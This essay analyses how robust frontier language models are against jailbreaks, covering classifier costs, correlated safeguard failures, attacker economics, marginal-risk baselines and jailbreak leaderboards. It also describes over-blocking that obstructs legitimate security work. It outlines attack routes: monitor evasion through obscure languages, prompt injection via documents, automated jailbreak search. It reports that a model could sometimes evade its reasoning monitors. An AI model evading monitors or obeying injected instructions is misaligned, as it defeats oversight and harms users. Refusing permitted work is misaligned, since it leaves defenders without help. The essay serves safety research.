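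| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system whose final version uses roughly 1% as much computing power as running the model itself. Outside testers spent about 1,736 hours on that version without finding a universal jailbreak. The low overhead removes one of the main reasons a developer might have for leaving such classifiers out.

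The evidence that the final version is more robust is weaker. If it were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced three to four serious flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison with the two middle designs is even weaker evidence, because their rates would have produced only about two flaws on average.

Most of the fall in refusals did not come from the new architecture. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

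Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore good evidence that the people who entered could not break the system, but a determined specialist may still succeed.

### When layers fail together

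Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, which miss 10%, 10% and 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent of one another, the share that gets through is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

If three layers of safeguards fail independently, one attack in 2,000 gets through. But a disguise that gets past one layer may also get past the others. If every attack that beats the strongest layer also beats the other two, 5% of attacks get through and the weaker layers add nothing. If only half of them do, 2.5% get through, which is still 50 times the rate for independent layers.

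Adding a different kind of safeguard may help a developer more than improving an existing one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. However, they measured this on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges, and an attacker who knew about both safeguards could look for inputs that beat them together.

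Human error can also make several layers fail together. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million conversations with contractors while its biology filters were off. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondary account, a single setting had turned off both the blocking and the logs meant to flag suspicious conversations for review.

Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and, The Next Web reports, found no clearly concerning misuse. However, two supposedly separate layers had depended on one switch. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, because parts that work alone can still be vulnerable in combination.

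### What a successful attack costs

These percentages are more useful when converted into an attacker's cost. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p. At $5 per attempt for fees and time, that is $10,000 with the three independent layers, but only $100 if the same inputs defeat all three. A fraudster who expects to make $1,000 from a success would carry on only in the second case.

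Account bans raise the cost further. If each failure carries a probability b of a ban, and replacing the account costs A, the expected cost per success becomes

(c + (1 − p) × b × A) / p

If one failure in ten leads to a ban and a new account costs $50, the two figures rise to about $20,000 and $195. Identity checks raise A, the price of a new account, because a convincing false identity costs more than a new email address.

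Both formulas assume that the attacker starts afresh each time, but a reusable jailbreak costs a lot to develop and little to use again. In the test of Anthropic's final design, finding one serious flaw took 1,736 hours of collective work, or about $174,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The person who found it reported spending only 30 hours, or $3,000 at the same rate, so an unusually skilled attacker might pay far less than the average.

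The $174,000 comes to $174 per use over 1,000 uses, but $17,400 per use if the developer notices and blocks the method after ten. Monitoring and quick repairs therefore raise the cost of each use even when they don't prevent the first success.

Safeguards can also reduce what an attacker gains, because jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with the other. However, the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

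### Attackers who can pay

Cost deters only people who expect to spend more than they gain. Spending $174,000 would put off most fraudsters but is trivial for a government. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company accepts that access to the most capable models could accelerate these programmes.

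Defenders of this view can reply that such attackers are few, and that safeguards are still worthwhile if they stop everyone else. This is convincing for fraud and common cybercrime, where the total harm depends on how many people take part. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a single success could be catastrophic. Anthropic went beyond raising the cost of abuse by launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In a report on an earlier set of safeguards, Anthropic says its standard does not require strong assurance against some threats it considers less likely.

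### Harmless users

Those blocks mainly affected people with ordinary questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* uses the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. Anthropic says that it expected many false positives and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

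In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now ask about their laboratory results or study for a biology exam with far fewer interruptions. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

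The trade-off is probably hardest in cybersecurity, where a blocked request may come from someone repairing the flaw that an attacker wants to exploit. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* concedes that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. Verified access helps, but it favours established organisations. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access, whose reviews may take several weeks.

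### Models that anyone can download

None of this protects an open-weight model, since anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. This also limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve, since an attacker can instead use the least protected model that has the ability they want.

The best reply is that safeguards on the leading closed models give defenders time. If open models are less than a year behind, defenders have some months to use an ability that most attackers lack. Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive work, was an attempt to use that time. Help Net Security reports that its members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. That figure comes from Anthropic and does not show how many were repaired. The value of the delay depends on how many of these vulnerabilities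 the members fix before attackers have a comparable model.

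## The view that only the added harm matters

Some researchers judge a vulnerability by how much harm it lets people do beyond what they could already do with open-weight models, search engines and textbooks. If it gives an attacker nothing new, these researchers give little weight to whether it has survived several generations of models or took a thousand hours to find.

Researchers call the extra harm "marginal risk" and measure it against a baseline of the tools, information and other models an attacker already has. The gain in what the attacker can do is called uplift, or "capability gain" on the scales that rate jailbreaks. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each write to one company, and each success costs the company $10,000. With ordinary tools 2% of them succeed, and with a jailbroken model 3% do. The fraudsters using the jailbroken model take $300,000, but only $100,000 of that is due to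 the jailbreak.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a jailbreak that doubles the success rate of a rare crime may do less harm than one that slightly raises the success rate of a common crime.

### Six steps for estimating the added risk

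Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk. They designed it for open-weight models, but most of it also applies to jailbreaks, since both give people the use of a model without its safeguards. The analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and how. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a government.
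2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people already do without the model.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little, and a filter may stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
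6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that the studies did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

They also worked through two cases, with opposite results. The first was automated search for software flaws. Hackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use similar tools to find and fix the flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, so they judged the added risk low.

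The second case was sexual imagery of real people, made without their consent. People made such images long before generative AI, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them. But open models made it much easier for non-experts to create images of a specific person, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable. Nobody can withdraw these models, because many of them run on a phone or laptop. Authorities can still act against people who distribute the images or the models adapted to make them.

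The low estimate for software flaws is less convincing now than when it was made. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Writing in 2026, Rescorla describes AI models as very effective at finding and exploiting flaws, and thinks attackers currently have the advantage. The method is still more reliable than the estimate, because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions and anyone can check whether they are still true.

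They acknowledge that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Few people seem to apply it thoroughly. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and other models.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people and not to others, then compare how they do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives some idea of what a novice would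 gain by bypassing them.

The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant items.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show which group did better, since two more successes would have put the group with models ahead.

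Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, many more than did. Because so few of the internet group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some of the other results favour the models. In cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks.

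The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the models may have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

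The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. The older models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model might not make those mistakes. Participants also had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and might have gained more with practice. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. A model that writes better answers may not help much with those skills.

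Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, so claims about how much those models would help a novice in a laboratory rest mainly on written tests and expert judgement.

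### People who would not otherwise have tried

Comparing success rates leaves out how many people make an attempt. If the jailbreak in the earlier example attracts another 500 fraudsters, total losses rise to $450,000 and the added harm rises from $100,000 to $250,000, even though the success rate is still 3%. Hong and colleagues recruited and paid their participants, so their trial could not detect this kind of effect.

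Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives a reason to expect AI to add harm. Any doctor could explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but few doctors are murderers. The essay attributes this to their long training, which instils a code of ethics along with the skills. AI can give people the ability without the training or the ethics.

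This is a good reply to the argument that a model's answers do no harm if the same information is already online. Information that only an expert can find and use becomes more dangerous when a patient adviser is there to explain it. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure the size of the effect. It is probably larger for fraud or hacking, where a model can write the message or program, than for laboratory work, where the novice still has to do most things by hand.

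### A baseline that moves

The baseline changes whenever somebody releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Rescorla writes that the leading Chinese models, which are also the best open ones, have historically lagged by six months to a year, but that two recent releases, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, are competitive on some tasks.

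With open models four months behind, a jailbreak that unlocks a new ability in January may add almost nothing by May, when anyone can download a model with the same ability. If the developer needs six months to repair the flaw, the repair comes two months too late to do much to limit access to that ability. But the four-month lag is an average across general tests, and open models may catch up faster or more slowly on a particular dangerous task.

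Attackers also have to take advantage of the alternative. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, list three conditions for one poorly protected model to make another model's safeguards redundant:

- Bad actors know that the poorly protected model exists and can help them.
- They can switch to it without much trouble.
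- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A fraudster who already pays for a well-known chatbot may not know of a suitable open model or how to run one. Jailbreaking the chatbot would then add harm, even though an equally capable alternative was available for free.

### When every developer measures against its rivals

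If developers count only the risk they add to what is already available, each dangerous release makes the next one look safer by comparison. The table shows what happens if every new model raises the overall risk by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Number of releases | Increase caused by the latest release | Increase since before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
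| 20 | 5% | 165% |
| 50 | 5% | 1,047% |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the middle column's comparison a "post-AI" baseline and the right column's a "pre-AI" baseline. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the danger as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once.

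Several developers' safety policies allow this reasoning. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the policies of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy was similar, but it committed the company to announcing any such change and remaining more protective than the rival.

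These provisions are understandable, since strict safeguards cost money and may achieve little if a criminal can easily use another company's model. But they let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. A company would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and developers struggle to judge even their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some cited conditions that depend on competitors.

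A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, objects that a laboratory may not handle viruses carelessly just because another one does. It also argues that a company can stay under any limit on marginal risk by releasing models in smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. The post concedes that this sum is too simple. Two models that offer a criminal the same help do not double the danger, and a commenter notes that the first dangerous system may account for most of the risk. The table above has the same weakness because it assumes every release adds something new.

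Other industries use baselines without letting the danger grow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. This prevents small increases in risk from accumulating. US aviation instead sets a fixed limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. AI developers rely on comparisons partly because they cannot yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe anywhere near that precisely.

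The choice of baseline should depend on the decision. A security team with ten jailbreaks to fix can reasonably start with those that add most to what attackers can do today. A fixed baseline is safer for deciding whether to release a model at all, because it shows how much risk has accumulated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially firm that developers of open-weight models should not justify a release by comparing it with their earlier releases, since they cannot take it back if the comparison is wrong.

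### What over-blocking costs defenders

Security professionals complained repeatedly in 2026 that safeguards were blocking defensive work. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, gave an example in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Writing secure code is ordinary good programming practice, but when he asked Claude Fable 5 for it, the system treated the request as cybersecurity work and passed it to a weaker model.

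Antipov (2026) collects several more cases in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said that a model stopped work as soon as it recognised a security task. Even researchers who had passed identity checks complained that the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A team that cannot run such a test may waste time on harmless flaws while a serious one stays open.

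Refusals are likely to do the most harm during an attack. According to a newsletter, *The Guardrails Catch The Wrong Hands*, restrictions on an AI tool slowed the people responding to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and they had to use a different tool. A newsletter is weak evidence, but *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, warns of the same problem and advises organisations to track how often their models refuse and to plan for refusals.

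Most of this evidence is testimony from people who would benefit from fewer restrictions, and nobody appears to have measured how many attacks succeeded because a model refused to help a defender. Some researchers in Antipov's article use AI only for preparatory work, so they don't consider the filters a serious obstacle. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security company Crowdfense, said his company prefers local models for finding flaws and writing exploits, but his reason was to keep the material confidential.

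The harm that refusals do to defenders should also be measured against the other models defenders could use. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told reporters that refusals push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models such as GLM. If those models are good enough to make safeguards useless against criminals, they should also be good enough for many defenders, so refusals would mainly be an inconvenience. If they are not good enough, refusals hurt defenders more, but they also hinder criminals more. It is therefore hard to argue both that attackers lose nothing from the safeguards and that defenders lose a great deal.

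Defenders may still find it harder than attackers to switch models. A hospital's security team might need permission to use a Chinese model, possibly in the middle of an emergency, while a criminal can prepare in advance and needs nobody's approval. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the technology services company WWT, argues on similar grounds that blanket refusals stop few determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders.

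A developer can weigh the harm a block prevents against the legitimate work it hinders by estimating who is blocked and what they do next. Suppose a block affects 1,000 people who ask for exploit code, of whom 50 are criminals and 950 are authorised testers. If 40 of the criminals get equivalent help from an open model, the block stops ten criminals and inconveniences 950 testers. That could be worthwhile if each of the ten would have shut down a hospital, but probably not if they would only have defaced a few websites.

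## Whether progress in models makes them harder to attack

A new model is usually more capable than its predecessor. Its developer has usually also put more work into safeguards and blocked some of the attacks that worked on the old version. Any of these changes could make the model harder to attack. If greater capability alone were enough, the problem would shrink as models improved, even without separate security work. If resistance comes from safeguards, only models whose developers have built them will have it. If it comes from fixes for known attacks, it may give little protection against new ones.

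### More capable models

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) says that some models have become more robust, but that his team has not yet seen evidence that greater capability is the main reason. He recalls that people had expected more capable models to see through tricks that fooled older ones.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a competition with Gray Swan in which people attacked a range of models. It then compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

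Even this weak relationship may overstate the effect of capability, because the companies with the most capable models also tend to have the most money for safeguards. But a single science test measures capability only crudely, which can hide a real relationship.

A security index from F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, also shows only a loose link between capability and security. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, ranked fourth of 31 for capability but 24th for security.

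Capability can also help the attacker. The institute gives the example of a user who writes in a language or code that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. If the developer upgrades only the main model, it may become easier to attack. F5 Labs describes a published attack on models' moral judgement that succeeded 44.8% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 91.1% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers think larger models did worse because they are better at following instructions, which also makes them useful.

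### Investment in safeguards

Companies have made some models much harder to attack by working on the problem directly. Davies's team measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for one model, because an attack that was already public worked on it. For another model, released six months later, they needed over seven hours and a new jailbreak.

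The same team found large differences between models and subjects at a single point in time:

| Comparison | Harder case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| One model, different subjects | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Recent models from different companies | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

The first row is strong evidence that investment in safeguards makes a model harder to attack. Both results involve the same model, so its capability cannot explain why one kind of request took 30 times as long to unlock. Davies attributes the gap to safeguards that companies built for biology.

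He calls time "a pretty rough metric". The result depends on who is attacking and how lucky they are, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. The ten minutes went to applying a known attack and the seven hours to inventing one, so they also measure different kinds of work. The institute describes the models in the six-month comparison only as two leading systems. If different companies made them, part of the gap may reflect the companies and not the passage of time.

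The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and its 2026 results are similar. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

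FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares companies more systematically, across five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Its 1,500 attacks combine 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

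Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed them down for each model and field:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if at least half succeeded.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, with the same pass mark.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the field and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

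They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models two weeks later, with these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |
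| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |

The average is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the random search cost only about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $14,000 figure has a different basis, because nobody can divide by zero jailbreaks. Suppose a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is

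(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If each combination has a probability p of working, the chance that all 1,000 fail falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. So if none of the 1,000 works, the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 would. An attacker would then have to test more than 300 on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues multiply that number by the cost of each test.

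The resulting figure mostly reflects the size of the experiment. Timm and colleagues give the same lower limit, $14,200, for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The same search failed against both models, but this does not show that Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as those of Claude Fable 5. An attacker with a different method might also find a jailbreak for less than $14,200.

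The low prices are uncertain too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24. The technical report also gives a figure of $206, which allows for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The models' ranking stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

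The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. In a sample of 600 responses that people checked by hand, the automatic grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would score about 61%, below the 75% mark.

Timm and colleagues attribute the two stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which fits Davies's explanation. Earlier models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack in the test. Grok 4.5 had fewer universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 only in biology, where the expert's universal attacks fell from ten to none. In each of the other four fields, it had as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

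### Why the stronger models still get jailbroken

A model can get a clean result on FAR.AI's leaderboard and still be jailbroken elsewhere. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's refusals, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks was universal against GPT-5.5, but the UK institute's experts, who could adapt their attacks, found a universal one.

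The 75% mark also excludes narrower jailbreaks. An attack that works on one dangerous request, or on half of them, counts as a failure on the leaderboard, even though its finder can truthfully claim to have jailbroken the model. And the leaderboard covers only weapons and cyberattacks, the subjects that companies defend most heavily.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude models on a much wider range of harm, using 7,826 requests on subjects from fraud to child safety. He counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated the answer harmful. Claude Fable 5, which had no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard, gave harmful answers in 2.72% of attempts under the two kinds of attack he ran against every model. The rate for cybersecurity requests was 0.28%.

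Both results can be accurate. The leaderboard measures whether an attacker with common techniques can get reliable help with the most dangerous subjects, while Franco's figure shows how often an automated attacker gets at least one harmful answer on any of thousands of subjects. A terrorist would care more about the leaderboard result, and a company putting the model in a public chatbot would probably care more about Franco's figure.

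### Known attacks and new versions

When a company releases a model, attackers first try what worked before. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tests new models against it. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the number that worked fell over three successive Claude releases, from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

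The fall is impressive despite some problems with the count. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN also sells a scanner that runs this kind of test. Hall gives no total for the catalogue, so the counts cannot be turned into percentages. If people found many of the attacks while working on Opus models, that would raise the Opus counts.

Some of the improvement probably came from blocking more requests of every kind. Fable 5 launched with classifiers that stopped many harmless questions, and a model that does not answer cannot give a harmful answer. Franco's results for three models show how much this can matter:

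| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate, both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, one persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against adaptive search disappears when unanswered attempts are excluded. Its resistance to a single persuasive rewording depends less on unanswered attempts. Among answered attempts, the attack success rate was still only 0.69%, compared with 3.07% for Opus 4.8.

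Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall. It resisted adaptive search on child safety better than Fable 5 did, with the attack success rate falling from 10.2% to 5.5%, but it was much easier to persuade on subjects such as fraud and psychological manipulation. Franco used a newer AI attacker against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may explain part of the difference. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

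F5 Labs found similar declines between versions. In November 2026, its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 98.00 and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, a score of 91.78. Opus 5.5 also scored slightly below Opus 5. Comparisons within one edition of the index are fairer than comparisons between editions, because a model's score can change erratically from one edition to the next. F5 Labs gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July but 70.28 in its August article. Grok 4.5 scored 45.20 in August, which is a great improvement on the older model's July score but a serious decline from its August score.

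Developers can guard against such declines by rerunning old attacks on each new model, which is called regression testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company did this for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and also ran new automated attacks. On its own set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths.

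OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques, which makes it further evidence for investment, although Astra's greater capability may also have contributed. The figure is a weaker predictor of resistance to outsiders' attacks if many of the test attacks resemble those OpenAI trained the model to refuse.

### More permissions and automated attackers

Attackers who do succeed now get a much more capable tool. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the UK institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

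OpenAI's own figures suggest that a jailbreak is roughly a fifth as likely to work on Astra as on GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, the expected harm per attempt would be higher on Astra if a successful jailbreak there allowed more than about five times as much damage. Nobody has measured the difference in damage, so it is impossible to say which model presents the greater risk per attempt.

Jailbreaks may also reduce the quality of a model's answers less than they once did. Claude Opus 4 became much worse at science questions when Anthropic's researchers jailbroke it, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found this loss disappears as models become more capable. The UK institute says its universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

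Agents also give attackers more places to put instructions. F5 Labs points out that a model that is good at applying a company's policies, as companies want, may also apply a false policy that an attacker has put in a document or support ticket. An agent with permission to issue refunds could then pay them on the attacker's terms. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, which should offset some of the added risk.

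Monitoring the reasoning a model writes before its answer may become a weaker safeguard as models improve. Timm and colleagues recommend this monitoring because the reasoning can reveal that the model is about to comply with a harmful request. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. However, OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules overall.

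AI has also made it easier to search for attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported what it believes is the first automated attack to defeat Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which had withstood nearly all human testers. Franco's attackers were open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on his institute's own machines. They obtained 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 without a human expert. In adaptive search against each Fable model, slightly more than half of the successes came at the first of three steps, which suggests that many requests were either easy to unlock or resistant to this attacker.

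Automation also helps defenders, and may help them more. A developer can run the same search before release without having its accounts closed, and can train the model on whatever it finds. OpenAI says it used automated testing in this way to find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. But the developer has to fix a large share of the attacks, because an attacker needs only one that still works. Davies reports that his team has produced more sophisticated attacks every time defences improved, and he expects this to continue wherever attackers are determined.

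### A measurement that would settle the question

Most published comparisons change the model and the attacker together. The UK institute's testers had six more months of experience when they attacked the later model, and Franco used a newer attacker for Fable 5.1. A better test would keep old models and attack tools available and try every tool on every model. The figures below, invented to show what such a test could reveal, are the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak.

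| | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with 2025 tools | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Attackers with 2026 tools | 2 hours | 8 hours |

In this example the new model is four times as hard to attack as the old one, whichever tools the attackers use. But an attacker who keeps up with the tools needs ten hours in 2025 and eight in 2026. The developer's claim that its model had become far more robust and a security researcher's claim that attacks had become slightly easier would both be true.

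Testers would also have to separate the possible causes of an improvement. Running the model with and without its classifiers would show how much each contributes. Including attacks the developer has never seen would show whether the improvement extends beyond known jailbreaks. Testers would also need to report how many harmless requests each version refuses, since a developer can lower any attack success rate by blocking more requests of every kind. As automated attacks improve, testers would need to count computing costs as well as expert hours.

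Developers could already publish part of this. Conley and Chang recommend reporting attack success rates for each family of attack with every new model, and delaying a release if the rate for a leading type rises by three percentage points. If Anthropic had applied that rule and obtained Franco's results, it would have delayed Fable 5.1, because the success rate for persuasive rewording rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

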